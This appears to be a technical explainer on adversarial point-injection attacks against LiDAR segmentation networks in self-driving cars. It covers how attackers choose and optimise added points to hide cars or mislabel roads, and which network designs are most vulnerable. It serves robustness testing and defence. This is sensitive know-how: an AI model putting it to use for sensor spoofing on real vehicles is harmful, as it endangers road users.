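# Adding points to LiDAR point clouds to attack segmentation networks

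## LiDAR scans, segmentation networks and attacks that only add points

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR sensor on the roof of a self-driving car sweeps laser pulses around the vehicle, typically ten turns a second. Each turn produces a scan, which is a three-dimensional cloud of points marking where pulses hit something and reflected back. Semantic segmentation gives every point in the scan a label such as road, car or vegetation. Neural networks assign these labels, and an attacker can make them mislabel points.

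A point-adding attack, which most papers call point injection, adds points to the scan without changing the original ones, and causes the network to mislabel some of them. For example, the network may label part of a parked car as road, or part of the road as grass.

### From laser pulses to points

Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* (2018) describes a typical spinning sensor, which has 32 infrared lasers, each with its own detector, in a rotating assembly. Each laser points at a fixed vertical angle, ranging from 25° below the horizontal to 15° above it, and the rotation carries all of them through the horizontal angles. One round of firings takes about 55 microseconds, during which the assembly turns 0.2° at 600 revolutions per minute and 0.4° at 1,200. A faster rotation therefore produces more scans per second, but the points in each scan are farther apart horizontally.

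A beam's vertical angle and a horizontal angle together define a ray, one firing direction of the sensor. Along each ray the sensor times the pulse. Light has to cover the distance twice, out and back, so the distance is r = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ the time between emission and detection. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface 30 metres away. With ω for the vertical angle and α for the horizontal one, the point's coordinates follow from ordinary trigonometry:

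x = r cos ω cos α, y = r cos ω sin α, z = r sin ω

Once the ray is known, only a point's distance along it can vary. A genuine point never lies between two rays, which already limits where a believable added point could lie.

The detector also measures how much light comes back. Datasets store this as a fourth number beside the coordinates and call it intensity, reflectance or remission. On the VLP-32C scale, surfaces that scatter light, such as clothing and tree trunks, get values from 0 to 100, and retroreflectors, such as road signs and number plates, get values from 101 to 255. Most segmentation networks take intensity as an input, so an attacker who adds a point has to choose its intensity as well as its position.

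A ray normally yields at most one point, though this depends partly on the sensor's settings. A laser beam widens as it travels, so a single pulse can hit both the edge of a near wall and the face of a far one. The Velodyne sensor can report the strongest return, the last return or both, but it separates two returns only if the surfaces are at least a metre apart. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) reports that automotive users generally prefer the strongest return. Some rays yield no point, such as those that go into the sky and hit no surface, and the sensor records their distance as zero.

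Successive LiDAR scans differ even when the scene is undisturbed. Rife and Li compared 30 successive scans of an Oxford courtyard from an almost still sensor. Distances along a ray that hit a plain wall had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A ray that hit a window gave three returns from the glass, at about 11.2 metres, and 27 from the room behind it. Distances along a ray through a tree were spread over roughly a metre. A stray point half a metre in front of a wall therefore looks odd, but in front of a tree it looks like foliage. The horizontal angles also drift a little. Velodyne specifies a rotation speed within 3 revolutions per minute of the setting, which is enough variation to shift the gaps between rays from one turn to the next.

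### A label for every point

*Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes how a vehicle uses segmentation labels to find obstacles and drivable ground. Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, separates foreground points from background points before it identifies the objects in front of the car. The path planner depends on the boundary between drivable ground and areas such as a roadside verge. The car has to rely on segmentation to find that boundary when its stored map doesn't cover the road or the road has changed since the map was made.

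Unlike segmentation, object detection produces a 3D box around each object found, with a class, position, size and heading, and no boxes for road or vegetation. Much of the research on false LiDAR signals concerns detectors, and its success rates do not carry over to segmentation. In the benchmark that Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) present in *ATLAS*, an injection attack succeeds when the detector draws a box that sufficiently overlaps a phantom vehicle, so the detector must take the added points for a vehicle. A segmentation test that looks only at the original points could score the same phantom as harmless, provided the road and the real cars around it kept their labels, even if the phantom affected the car's braking.

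Much of the segmentation research uses *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 22 driving sequences from KITTI, an older collection of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe. The scans come from a 64-beam Velodyne HDL-64E, and people spent more than 1,700 hours labeling them point by point. There are 23,201 scans for training and 20,351 for testing. The annotators used 28 classes, but tests on single scans use 19. Behley and colleagues left out three classes, among them erroneous measurements, and merged moving objects with stationary ones of the same kind, since one scan cannot show whether a car is moving. They score submissions online and do not publish labels for the test scans, so researchers who need true labels to compute or score an attack tend to use sequence 08, the part of the training data set aside for validation.

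The number of points in a scan determines how large a given point budget is in relative terms. Velodyne's *HDL-64E S3* data sheet lists about 1.3 million points per second with one return per ray. At ten turns a second, that makes 130,000 measurements per turn, or about 2,000 horizontal steps for each beam. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, who recorded KITTI, give an average of about 120,000 points per scan. Behley and colleagues report 4,549 million points in 43,552 scans, an average of about 104,000. By either average, 1,000 added points equal slightly less than 1% of the original scan. That is also the largest number Zhang and colleagues allow in the hardest setting of their benchmark, though they use a different dataset. Scans in nuScenes, another driving dataset, hold only about 40,000 points according to *Spherical Frustum Sparse Convolution Network for LiDAR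 Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2023), so the same 1,000 points would equal 2.5%. A comparison between datasets therefore has to state whether it fixes the number of added points or their percentage of the original scan.

### Four ways of presenting a scan to a network

A scan is an irregular, unordered list of points, whereas the convolutions that work well on photographs expect a regular grid. Designers deal with this mismatch in several ways. *DREAM* (2026) sorts current LiDAR segmentation networks into point-based, voxel-based and projection-based networks, plus hybrids that combine them. Projections come in two kinds, so there are four basic input formats.

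- **Raw points:** the network works on the list itself, as in PointNet, which computes features for each point, pools them into a summary of the whole cloud and labels each point from both.
- **Voxels:** preprocessing groups the points into small 3D cells, and the network applies three-dimensional convolutions to the cells.
- **Bird's-eye grid:** preprocessing drops the points onto a flat grid seen from above, each cell of which holds statistics such as average height, intensity and point density.
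- **Range image:** preprocessing lays the scan out as a picture whose rows and columns are vertical and horizontal viewing angles and whose pixels hold distance.

These conversions can merge or discard added points before they reach the network's first layer, so the format affects what an attack can do. But in all four formats, a point's label also depends on other points. A few laser returns from a car door look much like a few returns from a wall, and the network needs the surroundings to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore change a point's label by adding other points, without altering the point itself.

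### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network err. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, trace the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify it.

Attackers usually find such changes with the same tools used in training, a loss and its gradient. A segmentation network gives each point a probability for every class, and the cross-entropy loss for a point is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attacker chooses the direction of the change from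 the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls when each number in the input changes slightly.

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, write as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the input, y the true label and L the loss. Each number in x moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this step many times and, after each one, moves any result that is too far from the original back within the permitted distance.

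An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true labels to cause errors of any kind, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on a wrong label that the attacker picks, usually for a selected set of points. Zhu and colleagues consider two aims that matter for driving: hiding a parked car from an approaching vehicle, and making the network label the road surface ahead as vegetation. In a point-adding attack, the target points are the original points whose labels the attacker wants to change, such as those on the parked car or the road surface.

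In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the network's internals, including the weights needed to compute a gradient. Zhu and colleagues think this is realistic because someone could obtain a car of the same model and reverse-engineer it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the network's outputs. For Zhu and colleagues, this means submitting scans and reading the labels that come back. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for robustness tests, also includes a black-box method, Square Attack, for cases where gradients are not available. Zhang and colleagues use the term for a much weaker attacker, who never queries the network and knows only the sensor's published scan pattern. This attacker cannot try a thousand layouts and keep the best one, as an attacker with query access can. Because "black-box" covers both, a report of a test should give the number of queries, even if it is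 zero.

### Moving, removing and adding points

Attacks on point clouds fall into three groups in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025): perturbation, removal and injection. In set notation, with P for the original scan and P′ for the one the network receives:

- Moving replaces each point p by p + δ, with δ small. The number of points stays the same.
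- Removing keeps only part of the scan, so P′ ⊂ P.
- Adding keeps everything and joins a new set Z to it, so P′ = P ∪ Z.

The point budget k is the maximum number of points in Z. Given a set T of target points, an untargeted attack looks for the Z within this budget that maximizes the average loss over T when the network processes P ∪ Z.

Adding points is a harder search problem than moving them. An attacker who moves points has a gradient for each one from the start, and the size of δ is a natural limit on the change. An added point has no original position from which to measure a distance, and it has no gradient until the attacker places it somewhere. The budget limits only the number of added points, so nothing in P ∪ Z prevents one from sitting under the road or inside a wall. Any limits on position have to come from the sensor and the scene.

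An attack that only adds points leaves every original point in place, with the same coordinates and true label, so a tester can compare the network's output on each one before and after the attack. A removal attack may delete some of the points whose labels matter most.

The formula is also idealised. If a sensor records one return per ray, a new point on an occupied ray has to replace the existing one, so only an empty ray can gain a point without losing another. Some digital experiments ignore this constraint and append points to the file. They can still reveal a weakness in the network, but on inputs that the sensor might never produce.

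Adding points is worth studying separately because an outsider can do it. Moving a chosen point by a few centimetres without changing anything else is difficult without access to the car's data, but someone at the roadside can put up a piece of cardboard or a sign, or send false laser signals to the sensor. Zhu and colleagues investigate the first method, and Zhang and colleagues simulate the second. Both methods can also remove some of the scan's original points, for example those behind the new object.

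### Mean IoU on a toy scan

The standard score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union, or mean IoU. The IoU for a class is the number of its points that the network labelled correctly, divided by the number of points that belong to the class or were given its label. Behley and colleagues write this as TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct points, FP the points wrongly given the label and FN the points of the class that the network missed. The mean IoU averages this over the classes.

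Suppose a scan has 100 points, 90 on the road and 10 on a car. On the clean scan the network mistakes 2 road points for car and 2 car points for road. An attacker then adds 5 points, after which 6 more of the car's original points come out as road. Counting the 100 original points only:

| Class and scan | Correct (TP) | Wrongly given the label (FP) | Missed (FN) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, clean | 88 | 2 | 2 | 0.957 |
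| Car, clean | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Road, attacked | 88 | 8 | 2 | 0.898 |
| Car, attacked | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.167 |

The mean IoU falls from 0.81 to 0.53. The share of correct labels falls only from 96% to 90%, because most points belong to the road, where the labels are still nearly all correct. Mean IoU weights every class equally, so it still reflects errors in a small class. This matters in SemanticKITTI, where most points belong to road, pavement, buildings, vegetation and terrain.

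An average over 19 classes can also hide a complete failure in one of them. DarkNet53Seg, the best of the networks that Behley and colleagues tested in 2019, scored 49.9% overall, with 91.8% for road, 86.4% for cars and 4.7% for motorcyclists. If an attack had made that network miss every car in the test set, the car score would have dropped to zero, but the mean would have fallen by only about 4.5 percentage points, plus any drop in the other classes' scores caused by the mislabelled car points.

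Anyone who tests a network against added points must settle where the points go, whether a sensor could have recorded them in that scene, and how to measure the damage. Placement matters because a network that withstands 1,000 random points may still fail against a few well-chosen ones. If a sensor could not have recorded the points, the test covers only an attacker who can edit the data directly. Measuring the damage includes deciding how to score the added points themselves. If the network labels all 5 added points in the toy scan as car, and the tester enters car as their true label, the car's IoU rises from 0.17 to 0.41 and the mean IoU from 0.53 to 0.65, although the network still labels 8 of the car's 10 original points as road.

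## Choosing where to add points and optimising their positions

To find the worst effect that a limited number of added points can have, a tester must choose the attack's goal, how many points to add, where to place them initially and how to move them from there.

The loss depends on whether the attack is untargeted or targeted. Untargeted attacks are easier because any wrong label counts as a success, so their success rates are not comparable with those of targeted attacks.

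*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) sets a budget of 164 points for each KITTI scan, about 0.14% of the points in an average scan, and 500 for each scan in Waymo's driving dataset.

Starting positions matter because the usual optimisers do not move points far. In the same study, an added point can move at most 5 centimetres to 1 metre from its start, depending on the setting, so a point that starts behind a building will stay there.

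### Independent points, clusters and miniature aeroplanes

The method that later LiDAR studies use comes from work on single objects. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked a PointNet that gives one label to a whole cloud. Their objects came from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes in 40 categories. Each object had 1,024 points and fitted inside a ball of radius 1. They took 25 objects from each of ten classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify every object as each of the other nine classes, which made 2,250 targeted attacks.

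With P for the original cloud and P′ for the cloud with added points, their attack minimises

f(P′) + λ · D(P, P′)

The term f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the attacker's target class, and it drops to zero once the target class leads. D measures how far the added points lie from the object, and λ sets the balance between f and D. If λ is too large the attack fails, and if it is too small the added points become obvious, so Xiang and colleagues searched for a good value for each attack.

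They considered it infeasible to search all of space for good positions, so their initialise-and-shift method places each new point exactly on top of an existing one and then moves it by gradient steps. They started from what PointNet's designers call critical points. PointNet summarises a cloud by keeping only the largest value of each feature across all the points. A critical point supplies at least one of those maxima, and removing all the other points would not change the summary.

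All the attacks with scattered, independent points succeeded. They needed 51 added points on average when D was the average distance to the object, and 88 when D was the largest distance. Penalising the average left more obvious outliers.

Xiang and colleagues then tried adding compact clusters of points, which are closer to something a person could put in front of a sensor. They took 32 critical points from each of eight objects in the class they wanted the network to report, then found starting positions by running DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and discards isolated ones. To make the network classify a bottle as a chair, for example, they started the clusters where chairs have their critical points. The optimiser then shrank each cluster and moved it towards the object.

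| Shapes added | Success with clusters | Success with miniature aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The miniature aeroplanes had 64 points each and represented small drones hovering near the object. The optimiser could deform them only slightly, which explains the lower success rates. A single cluster also had to be large, about 0.54 across on average, compared with 0.18 when there were three clusters. Confining the points to one place therefore makes the attack harder, and a test with scattered points overestimates what an attacker with a single object could do.

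These attacks also depended heavily on the particular network. When Xiang and colleagues fed the clouds to a second PointNet, trained from different starting weights, the scattered points caused an error of any kind in less than 8% of cases, while three clusters did so in 48%.

### Using fewer points, and a distance that starts at zero

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) makes the number of added points part of the objective. The attack leaves the original points in place and considers at most K candidate points to add. Each candidate has a switch, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its displacement. The optimiser jointly minimises the sum of the switches, the distance between the original and modified clouds, and the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. The sum is a workable substitute for the count of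 non-zero switches, which is intractable to minimise in general. Candidates whose switch has reached zero by the end are discarded.

The candidates start as duplicates of randomly chosen original points. To see why this is convenient, take the Chamfer distance in the form that the 2022 detector study uses:

D(P, P′) = (1/|P|) Σ min ‖p − q‖ + (1/|P′|) Σ min ‖q − p‖

The first sum adds up the distance from each p in P to the nearest q in P′, and the second adds up the distance from each q in P′ to the nearest p in P. An attack that only adds points leaves all of P inside P′, so the first sum is always zero. In the second sum, each original point contributes zero, and so does a duplicate that is still in the same place as an original point. The distance is therefore zero when the search begins, however many duplicates there are, and grows only as they move away.

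Kim and colleagues also state that duplicates leave the network's output unchanged. This is true of PointNet's summary of the cloud, because repeating a value does not change a maximum, but not of a network that averages the points in a voxel. If a voxel contains points at heights of 0 and 3 centimetres, duplicating the higher point raises the average height from 1.5 to 2 centimetres. For such a network, a tester should measure the effect of the duplicates before moving any of them.

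On ModelNet40, the method succeeded in 89.0% of untargeted attacks, adding 38 points on average. Xiang and colleagues' attack, which Kim and colleagues adapted to the untargeted goal, succeeded in 73.6% with 200 points. The choice of starting points made less difference on objects from real indoor scans. Starting from critical points needed 29 points and succeeded in 88.0% of cases, while random starts needed 37 and succeeded in 90.2%. Random starts also work with networks that have no critical points.

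Chamfer distance is a weak constraint on a whole scan. In a scan of 120,000 points, one added point 10 metres from any surface raises the distance by less than a tenth of a millimetre, and so do 200 added points that are each 5 centimetres from a surface. Some studies square the distances, which makes the single stray point count 200 times as much as the other 200 together, so a reported Chamfer distance means little without its formula. The distance is also measured to the nearest original point, not to the one that the attacker duplicated, so a copy can slide several metres along a densely scanned wall with almost no effect on the Chamfer distance. A limit on the largest distance from any added point to its nearest original point would rule out the stray point, but not the sliding copy.

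### Duplicate and shift on a whole scan

Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, extended initialise-and-shift to segmentation and tested it on six networks using SemanticKITTI. The attack is white-box and has four steps.

1. Run the network on the clean scan, compute the cross-entropy loss, and take its gradient with respect to every point. The size of a point's gradient is its saliency.
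2. Duplicate the most salient points, up to the budget.
3. Give each copy the label of the point it came from.
4. Run projected gradient descent on the copies for 40 iterations, leaving the original points where they are.

Ranking points by saliency goes back to *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018), which estimates how much the loss would change if a point were removed. Deleting a point is not a smooth operation, so the method approximates it by moving the point towards the object's centre. A street scan has no such centre, and Mahima and colleagues use the plain gradient instead.

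Ranking starting positions for added points by the plain gradient over the whole scan favours places where the network was already close to an error. This is because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. Its size is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but 0.001 when p is 0.999. To test whether added points can hide a particular car from the network, it is better to compute the saliency from the loss on that car's points alone.

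The third step is needed because cross-entropy requires a true label for every point the network labels, and an added point has none. Copying labels assumes that the attacker has them. Mahima and colleagues allow the attacker to get them by running the network beforehand, but the copied labels then include any mistakes in its predictions. Copying also assumes that a copied point still belongs to its source's class after it has moved. This is reasonable for a copy 5 centimetres from a car door, but much less so for one that has moved a metre and now lies on the road. A spoofed point in mid-air belongs to none of the classes.

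Copied labels can also lead the optimiser to raise the loss at the added points without damaging the segmentation of the original scan. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at 90 original points and 10 copies, so that the average loss is 0.11. If the copies move until the probability of their copied label is 0.1, the average loss roughly triples, to 0.33, even if nothing changes at the original points. A tester can avoid this by averaging the loss over the target points only, which also makes copied labels unnecessary.

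The same method is common in tests of detectors. The 2022 detector study and *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) both start from the most salient points and use a Chamfer penalty to keep them close to the scan.

### Three steps of one copy

Take a copy that starts at (12.00, 3.00, 0.50) metres, with a step of 0.02 metres and a cap of 0.05 metres on each axis. The cap keeps x between 11.95 and 12.05, y between 2.95 and 3.05, and z between 0.45 and 0.55. With made-up gradient signs, three steps of projected gradient descent look like this:

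| Step | Gradient signs (x, y, z) | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +, −, + | (12.02, 2.98, 0.52) | (12.02, 2.98, 0.52) |
| 2 | +, −, − | (12.04, 2.96, 0.50) | (12.04, 2.96, 0.50) |
| 3 | +, +, − | (12.06, 2.98, 0.48) | (12.05, 2.98, 0.48) |

Only the signs of the gradient matter here, so a coordinate that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Mahima and colleagues also begin with a random displacement within the cap, which the example leaves out.

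The 5-centimetre cap applies to each axis separately, so the copy ends 5.7 centimetres from its start. It could be 8.7 centimetres away in the corner of the permitted cube. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues cap the total distance instead, which would limit this copy to 5 centimetres. Two studies that report the same 5-centimetre cap may therefore allow different movements.

The copy has also turned about 0.15° around the sensor. The Velodyne VLP-32C's rays are 0.2° apart horizontally at 600 revolutions per minute, so a copy that started on a ray now lies between two. The update treats x, y and z as free coordinates, without accounting for the sensor.

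Mahima and colleagues found that the distance the copies could move affected the networks more than the number of copies did, so any test report should state the limit on that distance as well as the point budget.

### Why the search is hard

Starting from duplicates avoids an enormous search. A region 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 5 metres high contains 50 million 10-centimetre cubes, and two points can occupy them in more than 10¹⁵ ways.

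Gradients help only where moving a point slightly changes the output. In PointNet, slightly moving a point that supplies none of the maxima does not change the summary of the cloud, so the point's gradient through the summary is zero. In networks that combine only nearby points, the same problem affects a point too far from the target points to influence them. Giving added points copied labels can hide this problem, because each added point then has a gradient from its own loss even when it does not affect any target point.

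An exact duplicate ties with its source whenever the network takes a maximum over points, and software often passes the gradient to only one of the two. The random displacement at the start of projected gradient descent breaks the tie. The 2022 detector study describes another problem, which arises when a network represents a voxel by the mean of its points. All the points in the voxel then have the same gradient, so copies placed there take identical steps, and the attacker gains little from adding more than one.

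Even with a useful gradient, the optimiser finds only the best position nearby. Xiang and colleagues reported that points tend to get stuck close to where they start, so the researchers put a lot of work into choosing the starting positions of their clusters.

Ranking points one at a time also ignores how they act together. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, studied this for attacks that move a few existing points of an object. They take the 256 points with the largest gradients and build up a group from them, accepting a point only if the attacker's loss stays convex, or very nearly so, in the group's joint displacement. The attacker minimises this loss, and convexity means that a blend of several displacements gives a lower loss than the average of the displacements applied separately. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the convexity test itself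 suits an attacker who minimises.)

Against DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours, Tang and colleagues' method succeeded in every attack on ModelNet40 and moved 62 points, while Kim and colleagues' method succeeded in 73.6% of attacks and moved 138. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Tang and colleagues tuned their own method for maximum success but ran the older methods with their published settings.

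If the most salient points all lie on the same small patch, each extra copy added there repeats the effect of the others. To avoid this, a tester can add the points in several rounds and recompute the saliency after each. The 2022 detector study removes points this way, because the importance of one point depends on which others are still there, but it chooses all its added points at once.

### Searching without gradients

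A black-box attacker who can query the network could estimate the gradient by moving each coordinate slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs. With 1,000 added points, this takes 6,000 queries for one step and 240,000 for 40 steps. Most black-box methods therefore change many coordinates at once and keep the changes that help.

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to hide objects from detectors or change the class a detector gives them. Each candidate is a small set of points, ten in the main example, within 0.2 metres of the object. The algorithm keeps 20 candidates. In every generation it favours the better ones, swaps coordinates between pairs and makes random changes. Simulated annealing then tries further small moves and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, so that the search can leave a poor local solution.

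While the detector still recognises the object, a candidate's score is 1 minus the detector's confidence. Once the attack works, the score also increases as the added points lie closer to the object and to each other.

Chen and colleagues report success rates of up to 90%. They set the algorithm to run for 1,000 generations, which means 20,000 candidates for one attack, not counting the extra trials in the annealing. An attacker could hardly send that many queries to a passing car, but could send them to a copy of its software.

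For segmentation, the average probability of the true class over the target points could replace the detector's confidence. If the network returns only labels, the score has to be the share of target points that keep their labels. That share changes in jumps, so many candidates will tie.

The Square Attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* searches by changing random square regions of the range image. A square can cover pixels that already hold a return, so the attack also changes existing points. A tester would have to restrict it to empty pixels to test point-adding alone.

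### Choosing locations from what a model relies on

An attacker without access to a network's gradients can also compute gradients on a different network and reuse the locations they identify. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, tested this on two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. They divided the space around an object into frustums, here 1°-wide wedges that open out from the sensor, and looked for the ones the detection depends on most.

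You and colleagues use integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path instead of taking it only at the final input. Their method moves the object's points from a corner of the surrounding region to their true positions in 25 steps and records the gradient at each step. This makes it less sensitive to the near-zero gradients of a confident network. They then convert the results to coordinates relative to the object's box, place them on a grid of 64 by 32 cells and sum them over many scenes to produce one map for all cars. Most of the map's high values lie along the edges of the box.

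The attack shifts or removes the points in the highest-ranking frustums. Against PointPillars on KITTI, it hid every car after changing 30 frustums, while random selection had to change all 50 in the region. On nuScenes, it hid 96.6% of the cars by changing 20 frustums. Simulated versions of two earlier attacks, which concentrate on the centre of the object, hid 78.3% and 73.5% with the same number of frustums.

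The maps also transferred between models. The attack hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND using a map computed on PointPillars, compared with 88.1% using SECOND's own map. This is the most relevant result for the kind of attacker You and colleagues assume, who has no access to the victim model's internals.

Once You and colleagues had chosen the frustums, shifting the points had almost the same effect as removing them. This suggests that the location matters more than the type of change, at least for hiding objects from detectors. However, the experiment does not cover added points or segmentation, and its main tests use cars only 5 to 8 metres away.

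The same may not hold for added points. When Kim and colleagues added points to ModelNet40 objects at the places with the highest plain-gradient saliency, 41.1% of the attacks succeeded, against 43.9% for randomly chosen places. On the indoor scans, the figures were 57.9% and 60.1%. The two studies differ in task, type of change and way of computing saliency, so we cannot tell which of these explains the different results. A tester who starts from salient points should therefore also run the attack from random starts, with the same budget, cap and number of steps, and report the stronger result for each network.

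## How the network's input format changes the effect of added points

The same added points can badly degrade one network's labels and barely affect another's, because networks convert the scan into different input formats. The conversion determines whether an added point remains in the input, and the network's layers determine how far away that point can change other labels.

### Raw points and PointNet's maximum

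PointNet summarizes a scan by taking the largest value of each feature across all points. It then labels each point using this summary and the point's own features.

The toy scan below has three original points and three features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original point on the road | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Original point on a car | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Original point on a wall | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
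| Summary of the clean scan | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Added point | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Summary with the added point | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Suppose the car point's own features give "car" a lead of 2.0 over "road", and the network subtracts 1.5 times the summary's second feature from that lead. The added point raises that feature from 0.7 to 1.5, so the lead falls from 2.0 − 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.95 to 2.0 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, and the label changes from car to road. The added point could be 50 metres from the car, because the summary does not record where a maximum came from. PointNet's real labelling layers do more than one subtraction, but they also receive the same summary for every point.

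The added point's values for features 1 and 3 are below the existing maxima, so they have no effect. A second added point with 1.4 for feature 2 would have no effect either. A few well-chosen points can therefore cause most of the damage, and further points add to it only if they raise other maxima. Consistent with this, Mahima and colleagues found that PointNet was the most vulnerable of their six networks to added points, but that the damage hardly changed as they added more.

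Adding points can raise a maximum in PointNet's summary of the cloud but can't directly lower one. It can do so indirectly through T-Net, the part of PointNet that computes a transformation from the whole cloud and applies it to every point to align the cloud. T-Net also takes a maximum over all points, so an added point can change the transformation, which can raise or lower the features of every original point.

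PointNet++ applies PointNet's method to small neighbourhoods, then to larger ones built from them. An added point is first compared only with its neighbours, and its effect has to pass through several levels before it can change the labels of distant points. In Mahima and colleagues' tests, PointNet++ was among the networks that resisted added points best. They suggest that PointNet does badly because it lacks information about each point's surroundings.

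Mahima and colleagues used versions of PointNet and PointNet++ that normalise the coordinates first, and they give this as a reason why small displacements affected these two networks less. Dividing the coordinates by 80 metres, for example, turns a 5-centimetre shift into a shift of about 0.0006.

Some ways of normalising coordinates can let a single added point affect every label. Suppose the software divides all coordinates by the distance to the farthest point, which is 80 metres in the original scan. A car 20 metres away is then at 0.25 in the network's coordinates. If an attacker adds a point at 100 metres, the car moves to 0.20 and the whole scene shrinks by a fifth, although no original point in the file has changed. Dividing by a fixed constant prevents this. Subtracting the mean position is fairly harmless, since one point 100 metres away shifts the mean of 120,000 points by less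 than a millimetre. A tester should state the normalisation formula and, if it depends on the farthest point, also run the attack with the added points confined to the original extent of the scan.

Some point-based pipelines also work on a random subset of the scan to save memory. If preprocessing keeps 40,000 of 121,000 points, only about 330 of 1,000 added points reach the network, and the selection changes each time. A single run is therefore a poor measure of the attack, and the tester has to average over several random subsets.

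### Voxels that absorb added points

A voxel network first assigns each point to a cell of a 3D grid. With 10-centimetre voxels, a point at x = 12.02 metres falls in the cell between 12.0 and 12.1. A copy shifted by 5 centimetres, to 12.07, falls in the same cell. But if the original point is at 12.07, the same shift moves its copy to 12.12, in the next cell.

If a copied point moves 5 centimetres along each axis from a random position in a 10-centimetre voxel, it stays in that voxel with a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. With 20-centimetre voxels, the probability is ¾ × ¾ × ¾, or about 42%. The same attack with the same limit on movement can therefore lose far more of its added points when the grid is coarser.

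The effect of adding a point to an occupied voxel depends on how the software fills the voxel. If it averages the points, an added point has less effect when the voxel already holds more of them. One added point shifts the average by half its distance from a lone original point, but by only a tenth of its distance from the average of nine. Distant objects have sparse points, so their voxels are easier to change than those on a car close to the sensor.

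Other software keeps only one point per voxel. Sparse tensor quantisation, a preprocessing step in the Minkowski Engine library, rounds the coordinates and keeps one point for each unique set of rounded coordinates. When a voxel contains both original and added points, software that keeps the first point it reads will keep an original one if the added points are at the end of the file, and an added one if they are at the start. The order of points has no physical meaning for the attack, so a tester should shuffle the points or at least report their order.

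Mahima and colleagues tested whether sparse quantisation protects a network. They attacked MinkUnet, a voxel network, and SPVCNN, which combines voxels with a separate branch for individual points, first without sparse quantisation and then with it. The attacks included both moved and added points. Sparse quantisation made little difference. Only MinkUnet became slightly more robust, and only to some of the attacks.

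One possible explanation is that most of the copies had moved into voxels of their own, where quantisation does not remove them. Counting the added points that remain after preprocessing would test this. The experiment's scores also included the labels of the added points, so a small change in the score does not show exactly how the added points affected the labelling of the original ones.

A point added to an empty voxel creates an occupied cell where the network previously had nothing to process. Three-dimensional convolutions then pass its features to nearby cells. A convolution that spans three cells along each axis reaches only one cell to either side, but many networks repeatedly halve the resolution and convolve again. After four halvings, a 5-centimetre voxel has become an 80-centimetre cell, and three of these cells span 2.4 metres. An added point can therefore affect labels some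 metres away, but its effect has to spread through neighbouring cells, whereas in PointNet it can reach distant parts of the scan directly.

Cylinder3D, another network that Mahima and colleagues tested, uses voxels defined by distance, horizontal angle and height instead of cubes. A voxel spanning 1° is 17 centimetres wide at 10 metres from the sensor and 87 centimetres wide at 50 metres. A copied point shifted slightly sideways is therefore much more likely to stay in the original point's voxel if it is far from the sensor.

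Rounding also makes good positions harder to find with gradients. A tiny movement usually leaves a point in the same voxel, so the gradient doesn't reflect the choice of voxel. It can show how to change the coordinates that the network receives as features, but it doesn't indicate whether a neighbouring empty voxel would be much better. An attack that relies only on gradients can miss such positions and make the network look more robust than it is. A tester can check for this by starting copies of a point in several neighbouring voxels and comparing the results.

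### Apollo's bird's-eye grid

The same rounding problem arises when preprocessing maps the points onto a flat grid. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) worked around it when attacking Baidu's Apollo driving software. Their method, Adv-LiDAR, tries to make Apollo report a nonexistent obstacle close to the front of the car.

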